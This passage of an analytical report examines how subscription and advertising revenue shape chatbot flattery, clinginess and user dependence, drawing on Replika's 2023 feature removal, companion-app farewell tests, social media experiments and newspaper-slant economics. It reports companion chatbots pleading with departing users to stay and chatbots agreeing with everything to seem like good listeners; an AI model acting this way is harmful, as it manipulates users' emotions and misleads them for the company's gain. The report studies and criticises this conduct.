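In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Replika responded by removing erotic role-play, a subscription feature, for users everywhere, and companions that had flirted the day before began answering "let's change the subject".

De Freitas and colleagues compared 3,072 posts on Replika forums from the weeks before the removal with 9,721 from the weeks after. The share mentioning refunds rose from 0.1% to 3.3%, and the share with words suggesting mental health problems rose from 0.13% to 0.65%. The researchers call this evidence correlational, and forum members are probably unusually attached. But the mood on the forums did not worsen in the same way at the same time of year in 2022, or after a different update in June 2023, so the removal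 probably caused much of the distress.

In late March, Replika let people who had joined before February return to the earlier version. A protest by attached users had brought back something they had paid for, as happened with GPT-4o two years later. Monthly subscribers could also threaten to cancel, but lifetime subscribers had already paid and could only ask for a refund.

Offering to restore a companion's old version only partly reduces the grief users expect to feel after an unwelcome update. In an experiment, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine that an update had made their companion cold. Users rated how much they would mourn it at 51 on a 100-point scale, compared with 8 if nothing had changed. If the company offered to bring the old version back, the rating was 39.

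Attachment can also let a company charge more. In the earlier subscription example, the user pays $20 a month and is worth $140 to the company. If the company raises the price to $25, it gains as long as fewer than about four additional subscribers in a hundred leave each month. If users are so attached that none leave because of the increase, each becomes worth $190.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about companion chatbots. A language model had judged the posts likely to come from teenagers. One user kept renewing a paid plan because losing access felt unbearable. Another considered spending money they could hardly spare to see how a new companion would develop without restrictions.

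About 15% of the posts touched on the company's control over the relationship, through subscriptions, updates, filters or data. Users described companions that forgot what they had been told despite repeated reminders, and one said that an update had left a character dead. Some copied old conversations into a new account. One thought that a character rebuilt on another service would not feel like the same companion, so even a right to transfer data might not make switching easy. The posts can't show how common these experiences are. The researchers paraphrased the posts to protect users, and nobody verified the users' ages.

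### Relief and dependence

Companions seem to help some lonely people. In an earlier study, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and other colleagues had 314 people talk to a companion based on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day for a week. De Freitas and colleagues cite this research as showing that companions can relieve loneliness, largely by making people feel heard. A week is too short to tell whether relief turns into dependence. But the short sessions are relevant to revenue because they suggest that a company can do people some good without keeping them talking all evening.

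The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues showed that feeling heard is not the same as being helped. A lonely person might reasonably pay for a companion that listens, and the company might find that the easiest way to make it seem like a good listener is to have it agree with everything.

The best-known evidence of harm from heavy use is the month-long study of ChatGPT mentioned earlier, in which the heaviest users fared worst, though ChatGPT is not a companion app. Participants chose how long to chat, but OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) explains that the researchers assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

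Emotional design had mixed effects in these comparisons. The engaging voice led to no worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text. Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but, at moderate use, with less dependence. Impersonal conversations tended to increase dependence, especially among heavy users. A company could therefore make its chatbot less intimate and still have dependent users.

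Less evidence comes from companion apps themselves. Chen and Hiniker cite a randomised experiment, *Love, Actually?*, in which companions drew time and energy away from some people's human relationships. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of emotional overreliance, such as compulsive use or handing important judgements to the chatbot, in 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They excluded role-play. They found at least one sign in 63% of the histories, but in only about 10% of users' messages. They found visible harm in 10.5% of the histories.

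Behaviour that looks like dependence is common among these users, but harm that shows up in their conversations is much less common. The conversations can't show harm that users never mentioned, or whether users would have been worse off without the app.

### Does funding explain the differences?

The farewell test offers a rough comparison, because the six apps earned money in different ways.

| App | Ads | Paid extras | Replies pressing the user to stay |
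|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Yes | Yes | 59% |
| Talkie | Yes | Yes | 57% |
| Replika | No | Yes | 31% |
| Character.AI | No | Yes | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | No | 0% |

Among the five apps that sold extras, the average was 43% for those with ads and 29% for those without. Five apps are too few to establish that advertising was responsible. Picking three of the five at random and labelling them ad-supported would produce a gap at least this large three times in ten. Chai also doesn't fit the pattern. It carried ads and, as Irvine and colleagues described, had earlier chosen its chatbot's replies to keep people talking, yet it pressed users less than either ad-free app that sold extras.

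Flourish shows that a companion app doesn't have to cling to its users. It gave no clingy replies in 200 tries, so its true rate is probably below 1.5%. Flourish is a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose written into its legal form, and it designed its app for mental health. The lack of clingy replies could be due to that purpose, to having nothing to sell, or to both. De Freitas and colleagues don't explain how Flourish covered its costs, so it can't serve as an example of a revenue model that works.

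The apps also differ in who writes the characters. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, many of them created by users. A possessive vampire character may beg people to stay because a user wrote him that way. The company still decides whether to allow and promote such a character, but outsiders can't tell from the reply whether the company had revenue in mind. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from training, developers' instructions or neither.

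A fairer comparison would give an ad-free subscription to a random half of the free users of one ad-supported app, then track in both groups how the characters respond to goodbyes and how attached users become. No company appears to have published such a comparison.

This evidence doesn't show that subscriptions alone protect users. Replika and Character.AI carried no ads and still pressed users to stay in more than a quarter of replies. A flat fee also gives companies more reason to discourage users from cancelling. When Rauh and colleagues told the characters that they were about to unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's answered, "Wait, please don't go!" Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* that Character.AI's warning to people deleting their accounts listed "the love that we shared" among the things they would lose.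 In the invented example, a subscriber brings in $14 of profit a month. If a plea persuades one departing subscriber in ten to stay for another month, each plea earns an average of $1.40, about 40 times what the advertising company makes by prolonging a chat.

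## What does social media show about selling users' attention?

Meta earns more than 97% of its revenue from advertising, and researchers have studied its sites and their rivals for much longer than they have studied chatbots that carry ads. They have measured how people respond to ads, to hostile posts and to limits on their own use. But none of the experiments below changed how a site made money, so the link between revenue and content still rests mostly on theory.

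### Users who believe the ads

Advertising can leave people worse off even if the ads hardly annoy them. In *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (2025, revised from a 2024 paper), Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues argue that the harm arises because some users trust ads too much. In their model, a platform mixes entertainment with ads for a product that suits only some users. An ad helps users judge whether the product suits them, but it can also make the product look promising to people it doesn't suit. Sophisticated users allow for this, while naive users underestimate how often it happens.

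Suppose the product suits 30 people in 100, and the ad looks promising to those 30 and to 28 of the other 70. A sophisticated user who finds the ad promising knows the chance of a good match is 30 in 58, or about 52%. A naive user who thinks such ads are never wrong is certain of one. If a good match is worth $100 and a bad one nothing, the sophisticated user would pay up to $52 and the naive one up to $100.

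The platform can earn more from naive users by showing them many ads than by charging them a fee. If it has to choose between a free plan with ads and a paid plan without them, it offers the free plan, unless naive users are almost as sceptical as sophisticated ones. It then shows so many ads that sophisticated users stay away. Naive users buy too much of the advertised product and end up worse off than if the platform didn't exist. Sophisticated users also lose, because the extra demand leads the seller to raise its price for everyone.

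Offering both plans at once increases the harm, because sophisticated users pay for the ad-free plan and naive users stay with the ads. Competition doesn't solve the problem. Two firms with identical products would normally undercut each other, but people who have seen different ads value the products differently, so both firms can keep their prices up. Naive users may learn from bad purchases, which reduces the harm in the model but doesn't remove it.

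This harm comes from what people buy, so it resembles sponsored steering more than flattery. The model also treats each user's time on the platform as fixed, so the platform has no reason to flatter anyone into staying. A similar mistake could still make flattery profitable, since people often think a flattering chatbot is objective. But someone who overrates praise may also pay too much for a subscription, so Acemoglu and colleagues' case against advertising doesn't show that subscriptions would protect people from flattery.

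### Which site is more extreme?

Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2021), in *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology*, model how a site's source of revenue affects its content. They assume that users with more extreme opinions enjoy posting more, and that everyone dislikes reading posts more extreme than their own. The site can delete all posts above a chosen level of extremeness, but their writers then leave. In the model, a site that sells advertising earns the same amount from each user, so it earns the most by having as many users as possible. A site that charges a fee may earn more from fewer users who will pay more.

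The table applies the model to 100 people ranked from the mildest to the most extreme, with invented values for how much they enjoy reading and posting.

| What users care about more | Who stays on the advertising site | Who stays on the subscription site |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | The mildest 60 | The mildest 35 |
| Posting | The most extreme 67 | The most extreme 31 |

When users care more about reading than posting, both the advertising site and the subscription site delete extreme posts. If the advertising site deleted nothing, the milder users would leave and only the 38 most extreme would stay. The subscription site deletes more because people will pay more for a calmer site. When users care more about posting, neither site deletes anything. The subscription fee then drives away the mildest users first, since they get the least from the site, so the subscription site ends up more extreme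 than the advertising site.

So neither subscriptions nor advertising always produces milder content. Liu and colleagues also find that a subscription site always gains from better tools for detecting extreme posts, while an advertising site may not. This finding is only a loose guide to whether advertising would also weaken a chatbot company's interest in detecting sycophancy. In their model, sites delete posts because other users dislike reading them. Nobody else has to read a chatbot's compliments to one person, so a company could flatter the people who enjoy it without driving away those who don't.

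### Facebook without the ads

People tolerate ads on Facebook surprisingly well. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social media advertising loads as prices*, recruited 1,810 American users who installed a browser extension on their computers. The extension recorded their activity for six weeks. It then hid most ads from one group and showed another group ads that Facebook had chosen for other people. Each group had its own control group.

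Hiding the ads cut their share of what people saw by 82%, from about an eighth to less than a fiftieth. People then looked at 9% more posts and comments, but spent only 6% more time on Facebook, or about 40 seconds a day. The rise in time was not statistically significant in the main analysis, though it was in two others that gave less weight to extreme values. Hiding the ads also did not significantly change how much money people would want to give up Facebook for four weeks.

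This weak response gives a company good reason to show more ads. If it held for large increases too, doubling the ads on Facebook would cut the time people spent there by about 7% but raise the number of ads each person saw by roughly 80%. Each extra minute on the site would earn about twice as much, so anything that kept people there would become more valuable. Chatbot users may be less tolerant of ads, because an ad beside advice about an illness could seem more intrusive than one between holiday photographs.

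Facebook's users reacted more strongly to badly matched ads. Over 19 weeks, those who saw ads targeted at other people spent 13% less time on the site than their control group. A company that learns more about its users can therefore gain more clicks and more use. This gives a chatbot company more reason to get users to confide in it.

The researchers used their results to simulate an ad-free Facebook that charged a fee. Its profits were about the same as with advertising, but consumer surplus was lower. People are much more sensitive to fees than to ads, so a fee would drive many of them away, which would make the site less useful to those who stayed. When users could choose between ads and a fee, about 17% paid.

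These results depend partly on a rough assumption that people would pay a twentieth of what they would demand to give Facebook up. Someone who wanted $100 to leave for four weeks would therefore pay $5 to stay. The researchers took this ratio from earlier work, and a higher one would make subscriptions more profitable.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues say that advertising compares well only if the quality of the content stays the same. That condition leaves out the main worry about flattery, that a company paid by advertisers will offer different content from one paid by its users. Suppose a free site with ads is worth $10 a month to a user, and an ad-free version is worth $11 but costs $6. She gains $10 from the free site and $5 from the paid one. But if relying on ads leads the free site to choose posts worth only $4 to her, she is better off paying.

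The experiment couldn't detect such a change. The extension hid most ads, but only after Facebook had chosen what to show, so participants were still using a site designed to sell advertising. People who pay for an ad-free chatbot could likewise be using a product designed to sell advertising.

### What people click on and what they want

Some of the same researchers had found in an earlier experiment that worse content can hold people's attention. For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2022), they recruited 742 people and used a browser extension to hide rude or hateful posts and comments from a random group of them on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. The extension hid anything that, by a computer model's estimate, at least three in ten people would call toxic, which was about 7% of what the group would otherwise have seen.

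When the extension hid hostile posts, participants spent 9.2% less time on Facebook (1.3 minutes a day) and saw 27% fewer ads there. On Twitter they saw 6% fewer ads. They also spent 22% more time on related websites where the extension hid nothing, such as Reddit. A site that removes hostile posts may therefore lose some users, and the revenue they bring, to rivals that leave such posts up.

People didn't necessarily value the hostile posts, though. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. There was some evidence that participants would want more money to reread a hateful post than a neutral one, but no such difference for posts that just contained a lot of swearing. Curiosity made people click on both hateful and profane posts, whether or not they disliked the post.

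Twitter's ranking algorithm shows a similar gap between what users do and what they say they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two sets of ten tweets for each of 806 users. The algorithm had picked one set by predicting what the user would respond to or linger over. The other was the latest tweets from accounts the user followed. In Twitter's own earlier tests, the algorithm had increased the time people spent on the site.

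When users were asked whether they wanted to see tweets like the ones shown, they rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the latest tweets. For political tweets, they preferred the latest ones by 0.18 standard deviations. The political tweets the algorithm chose were much angrier, and its choices generally left users feeling worse about people on the other side of politics.

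One remedy is to rank posts by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by picking the ten tweets each user rated highest. The selected tweets were less angry and less partisan, but largely because the ranking dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. The effect might be weaker on a real site, because the researchers had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from. When they broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, hostility fell without users seeing more from their own side.

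This finding suggests that chatbot companies could still end up with a chatbot that agrees with everyone if they measured success by satisfaction surveys instead of daily visits, because people may sincerely want to hear that their side is right.

### Does better content always cost engagement?

The effect of removing content from a feed depends on what the company replaces it with. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative feed rankings on 9,386 people during and after the 2024 American election campaign. Some moved constructive posts up the feed, while others added reliable news or posts likely to interest both Democrats and Republicans. Over about six months, the rankings slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties, by an average of 0.03 standard deviations.

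Daily use fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X (formerly Twitter). So the same improvement can reduce use of one site and increase use of another. People also reported slightly fewer good experiences on social media, so the extra time on X may not mean they enjoyed it more.

A cruder change can reduce use much more. In an experiment with 8 million users of a TikTok-like app in India, Kalra (2025) replaced the personalised feed with random posts. Exposure to toxic posts fell by 27%, but use of the app fell by 35%. Random selection also removes the jokes, songs and hobbies that people came for, so much of the drop in use probably had little to do with toxicity. A company that removed flattery by making its chatbot cold and unhelpful could likewise lose users and wrongly conclude that they want to be flattered.

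Spending less time on a site also doesn't necessarily leave people better off. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) followed 664 people in another six-week experiment. They found that hiding toxic posts worsened symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations and raised the share of people with at least moderate symptoms by 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar share of random harmless posts had no such effect.

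The researchers think loneliness was the main reason. Some of the hidden posts came from friends or political allies, and losing them may have left people feeling cut off. This is one fairly small experiment with a surprising result, but it should make companies cautious about removing flattery from a chatbot that lonely people rely on. They would need to measure how those users fare afterwards as well as how often they come back.

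### Using it more than you meant to

What people want on reflection can also differ from what they do an hour later. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) define addiction by two measurable features. The first is habit, where using something today makes people want it more tomorrow. The second is a self-control problem, where people use something more than they would have chosen in advance. Together these come close to describing dependence on a chatbot, although neither shows whether the chatbot displaces other help or relationships.

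In 2020, researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults and recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. To test whether use was habit-forming, they paid a random group $2.50 for each hour of use cut over three weeks. The group's use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. The group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that.

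To test self-control, the researchers let another randomly chosen group set daily time limits, most of which they couldn't immediately override. Without any reward for doing so, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept those limits until the last weeks of the experiment. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. People would give up an average of $4.20 to have the limits for three weeks, which makes little sense unless they expected to use their phones more than they wanted to.

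The researchers put both results into a model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This estimate is larger than the effect of the limits because each lapse also strengthens the habit. The amount varies widely between people. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song report in a 2026 policy paper with almost the same title that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

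The participants were not a representative sample, and the experiment took place early in the pandemic, when screen time was unusually high. The 31% figure also depends on assumptions about how habits fade. And someone who wishes they spent an hour less on Instagram may still be glad to have it.

A site that sells ads earns money from those 48 minutes. If its revenue rises in proportion to time, a limit that cuts use by 16% also cuts revenue by 16%. A subscription service could offer the same limit without losing fees, as long as people didn't cancel, and might attract customers who want one. But the experiment covers apps that mostly depend on advertising and has no subscription service to compare them with, so it can't show that advertising caused the overuse. People also overuse services they pay for, as when they stay up too late watching programmes on a paid subscription.

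The Reddit users who wrote standing instructions telling ChatGPT to challenge them were restraining the product in advance, much as people do when they set a time limit. In the policy paper, Allcott and colleagues call for more research to distinguish features that are merely engaging from those that people use in the moment but would rather not have. A chatbot company could study flattery this way by asking users at the start of a month how candid they want the chatbot to be, then randomly giving each a candid or flattering version. If users who asked for candour sent more messages when given the flattering version, the extra messages would be weak evidence that they wanted flattery.

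### How far chatbots resemble feeds

A social media feed can only select from what other people have posted, while a chatbot writes a new answer for each user and can praise that person's short story or take their side in a quarrel. This gives a chatbot company more precise control over flattery than a social network has over its feed. Flattery is also easier to remove than angry posts, because a chatbot company can retrain its model, but a social network can't stop its users from writing angry posts.

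Chatbots also cost more to run than social networks, which weakens the financial incentive to increase use. In the earlier invented example, someone sends 300 messages a month, each earning 3 cents from ads and costing 2 cents to answer. Suppose that removing flattery reduced use by 9.2%, as hiding toxic posts did on Facebook. Each month, the company would lose 83 cents of ad revenue per user but save 55 cents on computing, for a net loss of 28 cents. A social network with the same ad revenue and almost no cost for extra use would lose nearly the full 83 cents.

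People may also find it easier to leave a chatbot than a social network. Someone who dislikes their Facebook feed may stay because their friends are there, but they can switch chatbots without persuading anyone else to move. That should make it riskier for chatbot companies to annoy users with flattery, except for users who are already attached to a particular chatbot.

Social media therefore offers good evidence that engagement can rise without people getting more of what they want, but much weaker evidence that advertising is the cause. To test the effect of the revenue source, researchers would have to assign some services to rely on fees and similar ones to rely on ads, then wait long enough for each company to change its content in response. Meta's paid ad-free option in Europe falls well short of such a test, because users choose whether to take it and the company still earns most of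 its money from advertising.

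## Do paying readers get news that flatters them less?

Newspapers have been funded by subscriptions, advertising and political parties, so they offer a wider range of funding to compare than social networks do. Readers who pay directly may not get more honest news. Some may pay to hear that they were right, which gives a newspaper that depends on them a reason to confirm their views.

A newspaper can flatter its readers through slant, which means selecting or wording news in a way that favours one side's views. In *The Market for News*, Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) imagine two reports on a rise in unemployment from 6.1% to 6.3%. One says the number of people out of work has grown by 200,000 and quotes a pessimistic economist. The other says unemployment inched up by just 0.2 percentage points and quotes an optimistic strategist. Both are accurate but leave very different impressions.

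### When readers like to be right

Mullainathan and Shleifer assume that readers dislike both distorted news and news that contradicts their beliefs. If readers dislike the two equally, a newspaper does best to report a point halfway between the facts and the beliefs of the readers it wants to please.

Suppose the readers in a city are spread evenly along a scale of opinions about the economy, from −1 for the gloomiest to 1 for the most cheerful, so that half are gloomy and half are cheerful. The latest economic figures are mildly good, at 0.4 on the same scale.

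| Readers and newspapers | What readers are told |
|---|---|
| Readers want only the facts, with one or two papers | 0.4 |
| Readers are divided, with one paper | 0.2 |
| Readers are divided, with two papers | −0.55 in one, 0.95 in the other |
| Every reader is at 1, with one or two papers | 0.7 |

A single newspaper aims at the middle of the scale to keep readers on both sides. When a second one enters, the two split the city's readers, and the gloomy paper reports mildly good news as bad news. They aim at −1.5 and 1.5, beyond their most extreme readers. This lets them charge more, because papers that differ more have less reason to undercut each other. In this example, the price equals the distance between their targets, so it is 3 instead of the 2 they would charge if they aimed at −1 and 1. If either paper moved further out on its own, it would lose more from departing readers than it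 gained from the higher price.

When all readers agree, competition drives the price down to the cost of supplying the paper but leaves the slant at 0.7. When readers disagree and each paper slants by leaving out unwelcome facts, a careful reader of both papers can at least put the whole story together, because the gloomy paper prints what the cheerful one omits.

These newspapers earn all their money from readers, so the model directly challenges the idea that paying readers get more honest news. Its assumptions even favour advertising in one respect. If both papers were free and advertisers paid the same amount for every reader, neither would have a price to protect, so each would gain readers by moving towards the other. Both would then aim at the middle and report 0.2.

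### When readers take agreement for accuracy

Newspapers may lean towards their readers' beliefs even when readers want only the truth. In *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro point out that readers often can't check a story themselves, so they judge a newspaper partly by whether its reports seem plausible. A report seems more plausible if it fits what they already believe.

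Suppose readers are 70% sure that their local hospital is safe. Half of all newspapers are excellent and always find the truth, while the other half are ordinary and find it 75% of the time. If every paper prints what it finds, readers should put the chance that a paper is excellent at 54% if it reports that the hospital is safe, but at 43% if it reports that the hospital is dangerous. So an ordinary newspaper whose reporters find a danger can protect its reputation by calling the hospital safe, although there is a 56% chance that the danger is real.

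This changes if the story can be checked later, because a newspaper that gets the hospital wrong then reveals that it is ordinary, so it risks more by ignoring what its reporters found. With these invented numbers, a paper that wants the best average reputation does better by reporting honestly once the chance that the truth will come out exceeds about 61%. A rival newspaper can expose the mistake, so competition can improve accuracy here, whereas it doesn't in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model.

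The two theories therefore imply different remedies. Better checking should reduce slant if readers want the truth, but readers who enjoy having their views confirmed may keep buying a slanted newspaper even after someone has shown them its mistakes.

### Readers or owners?

American newspapers seem to follow their readers' politics. In *What Drives Media Slant?*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) measured the language of 429 daily newspapers in 2005. They first found phrases that one party in Congress used much more than the other. Republicans, for example, said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. The researchers then counted how often each newspaper used these phrases in its news coverage.

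Newspapers in more Republican areas used more Republican language. Readers' politics explained about 20% of the differences in measured slant, or 22% among newspapers in the same state. Owners explained about 4%, which was not statistically significant. Papers with the same owner were hardly more alike than others after adjusting for where they were published and how people there voted.

The 20% figure probably understates readers' influence, because the researchers attributed about 63% of the variation in their measure to error. If that error is unrelated to politics, readers' politics would explain about half of the real differences and owners about a tenth.

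Within the same city, newspapers with more Republican language sold relatively better in postal areas where more political donors gave to Republicans. On average, newspapers were close to the slant that Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated would earn the most. Moving one standard deviation away from that slant would cut a newspaper's profit before fixed costs by about 18%, although the true figure may be much smaller or larger.

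This is good evidence that newspapers have a financial reason to match their readers' politics. It doesn't show that they mislead anyone, because the measure compares newspapers with each other rather than with the truth. The newspapers sold both copies and advertising, so the study also can't show which made matching readers' views profitable.

In *The Demand for News*, Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024) tested more directly what readers want. They changed American voters' beliefs about whether a news outlet was biased left, biased right or unbiased, then measured demand for a newsletter covering its articles. Right-wing voters were much less interested when they thought the outlet leaned left, but not when they thought it leaned right. Left-wing voters showed the reverse pattern.

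Bias towards their own side should also have put people off if they cared only about accuracy, and attracted them if they cared only about confirmation. Chopra and colleagues conclude that people trade off accuracy against confirmation. Mistaken trust can't easily explain the result, because voters wanted the newsletter about as much even when they believed the outlet was biased in their favour. A publisher that slants towards its readers may therefore win few new ones but also lose few, which resembles the levelling-off in the chatbot experiments. However, people who want a newsletter may not be willing to pay for one every month.

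### Freed from parties, tied to advertisers

Advertising has made some newspapers more independent. Many American newspapers in the nineteenth century depended on political parties, and Martin, Pfiffer and Vasserman (2026), in *What do news readers want?*, credit advertising with helping them become independent. The main evidence they cite is Maria Petrova's *Newspapers and Parties* (2011), which found that places with higher advertising revenues were more likely to have newspapers independent of any party, and that new newspapers there were more likely to start out independent. The pattern held when Petrova predicted advertising rates from local rules on outdoor advertising and newspaper distribution, which makes it more likely that advertising caused the independence.

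However, these newspapers were replacing party money with advertisers' money, so Petrova's result doesn't show that they would have been more partisan if readers had paid the whole cost. An independent newspaper can also flatter its readers by telling them what the whole town believes.

Advertisers can also have a bad influence. In *Do Ads Influence Editors?* (2006), Jonathan Reuter and Eric Zitzewitz found that three American personal-finance magazines were more likely to recommend a company's investment funds if it had advertised more with them, even after accounting for the funds' characteristics. They found no such link at two national newspapers. The magazines relied more on fund companies for their advertising, which may explain the difference. The harm to readers seems to have been small, since the recommended funds later performed about as well as those the magazines would probably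 have picked without the bias.

Car recalls are a more serious case. Graham Beattie, Ruben Durante and colleagues report in *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (2021) that American newspapers gave less coverage to safety recalls by manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years. The gap was larger for more severe recalls. Readers would presumably have wanted to know about a dangerous fault in their cars, so the newspapers seem to have limited coverage for the advertisers' benefit.

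That is close to sponsored steering and quite different from flattery. It suggests a form of steering that users would find hard to notice, since a chatbot could leave a car's recall out of its advice without praising the car. A company with as many advertisers as OpenAI would lose relatively little if any one of them left. But advertisers in the same industry may want the same information left out, and losing all of them would cost more.

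### What people read and what they pay for

Some recent studies compare the articles that hold people's attention with those that make them subscribe. In *Engagement vs. Commitment*, Yan and Miller (2026) followed registered users of a major European newspaper's website for 40 weeks in the late 2010s. The newspaper sold advertising and charged about $35 a month for full access. The researchers used a language model to identify polarising articles, including those written in emotional, us-against-them language.

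People who choose inflammatory articles may differ from those who don't, so the researchers looked for changes in reading that weren't caused by readers' own preferences. They first used weeks when the newspaper happened to publish more polarising articles on the topics a given user usually read. Reading one more emotional article in a week raised time on the site by about 12%, a result that was only just statistically significant, and had no detectable effect on subscriptions. People opened more articles but didn't visit on more days.

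The researchers then compared readers in a country holding a national election with readers in a neighbouring country that shared its language but wasn't voting. One more emotional article lowered the chance of subscribing that week by an estimated 1.6 percentage points, and existing subscribers became more likely to leave. A drop that large can't apply to the average reader, whose usual chance of subscribing in a week was only 0.63%, but the direction of the effect is more believable. People may also have subscribed less because they could get election news free elsewhere, though readers in the voting country used the site more during the election, which counts somewhat against that explanation.

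So a newspaper funded by page views would have had more reason to publish these articles than one funded by subscriptions. But articles that provoke readers do not necessarily match their views. Yan and Miller found no sign that the effects depended on readers' own politics. When the newspaper published more articles that opposed readers' usual leanings on the economy, globalisation or the environment, those readers read more of them. This newspaper had a reputation for covering all sides, so people who only wanted their views confirmed may have subscribed elsewhere.

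Martin and colleagues studied a daily newspaper in a large American city, using four years of records and more than 600 million article visits. Its website asked people to subscribe after a small number of free articles, but never told them how many they had left. The researchers could therefore compare readers who hit the paywall at a particular article with similar readers who didn't.

Readers were willing to pay about twice as much for the average article by a local news writer as for one by an entertainment writer. In the researchers' model, a newspaper maximizing subscription revenue would move staff towards local news and business, while one maximizing traffic would move them towards entertainment. Even so, digital subscriptions didn't cover the salaries in any section.

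Paying readers therefore seem to get more news that helps them understand their city. But Martin and colleagues did not measure slant, so the extra reporters could still tell local readers what they want to hear.

### Narrower topics or friendlier opinions?

A website can also give people more of what they like by recommending different articles to each person. *The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) describes an experiment testing this on a large German news site that had no paywall and earned most of its money from advertising. From December 2017 to May 2018, the site randomly assigned each session to one of two versions of its homepage. Editors ordered all the articles in one version, while in the other an algorithm filled the fourth position with an article from the category the user was most likely to click on.

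The algorithm raised clicks on that position by about 4% when the researchers compared sessions by the same user, and by about 18.5% for someone who had visited 50 times. Editors did better with readers the algorithm had little data on, and on days with surprising news. *The Editor and the Algorithm*, the published version (Peukert, Sen and Claussen, 2024), estimates that the best combination of editors and algorithm could raise clicks by up to 13%.

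Claussen and colleagues estimate that if personalising the whole homepage raised clicks by 3.75%, the site would gain 4.5 million page views and about $18,000 in advertising revenue a month. At the European newspaper's price of $35, it would take only about 520 subscribers to bring in as much. A publisher that can sell subscriptions therefore has good reason to keep a few hundred loyal readers, even if that means giving up millions of clicks.

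The algorithm also narrowed the range of topics that people read about. This effect grew as they used the site more and was stronger among people with more extreme political views. But the researchers measured variety across categories such as politics, sport and finance, not whether articles agreed with the reader. Someone who gave up the sports pages to read both sides of a tax debate would count as reading more narrowly, even though they would see more disagreement.

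Personalisation doesn't always narrow topics. The Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten now personalises more than 90% of its front page for logged-in subscribers. In IJNet's *How Norway's Aftenposten reinvented its homepage with AI-powered personalization*, the newspaper reports that readers, particularly those in their thirties, saw a wider range of topics, and that the click rate on personalised positions grew by about 25% in a year, compared with 4% the year before. The year-to-year comparison can't rule out other causes.

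In a two-week A/B test on another large news platform, Verachtert, Falk and Bauer (2026) made recommended articles less similar. People clicked more often, and in a follow-up study they found the recommendations more relevant. A publisher can therefore increase variety without losing clicks, at least for two weeks. But articles with different wording may still have the same political slant.

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned readers to a news recommender trained to increase either clicks or subscription renewals, then compared how often each version recommended articles that agreed with its readers' views. That would be the most useful news experiment for judging how subscriptions affect flattery.

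### A newspaper for one reader

A chatbot's answer has to please only one person, so each user is like a city in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model where all the readers agree.

Suppose a woman is sure her café plan is good (1 on the scale), but the evidence is mildly against it (−0.4). A chatbot that knows her opinion does best to rate the plan at 0.3. Its rival does the same, so competition lowers the price of the advice without making it more accurate. Asking a second flattering chatbot may not help, because it may leave out the same things as the first, whereas someone who reads two opposing newspapers can use each to fill in what the other left out.

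She would get a more accurate rating if she hid her opinion. The chatbots would then have to tailor their answers to the average user. If people's opinions of such plans averaged zero, the chatbots would rate hers at −0.2, which is still too high but would at least warn her. The ChatGPT users on Reddit who pretended to be a different person had found a similar remedy.

Tailoring answers to each user also removes advertising's advantage in the model. Free newspapers move towards the middle only because each has to please many people with one edition. A chatbot can give each user the slant they like best, whether it charges a fee or is free and earns the same from every user. On these assumptions, neither source of revenue produces less flattery than the other.

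The reputation model is more hopeful about subscriptions, but only when users learn the truth while they can still cancel.

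## Which laws and market arrangements could weaken the pressure?

Most of the chatbot laws that American states have passed protect children or people at risk of suicide. A company can profit when its chatbot praises an adult's bad business plan, without breaking any of them.

A remedy can change what a company is paid for, what it measures, how it trains its chatbot, what users can see, or how easily they can leave. Most laws so far regulate chatbot design.

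| Law or official action | Status | What it regulates |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Design |
| California's SB 1119 | Signed September 2026, main duties from July 2027 | Design, harm and ads to children |
| New York's companion law | In force since November 2025 | Design |
| New York's law on minors | Signed October 2026, in force from January 2027 | Design |
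| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Opened September 2025 | Nothing directly, but it asks about revenue |
| State attorneys general's letter | Sent December 2025 | Nothing directly, but it asks for changes to design and management |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | Bill introduced in Congress in 2026 | Revenue |
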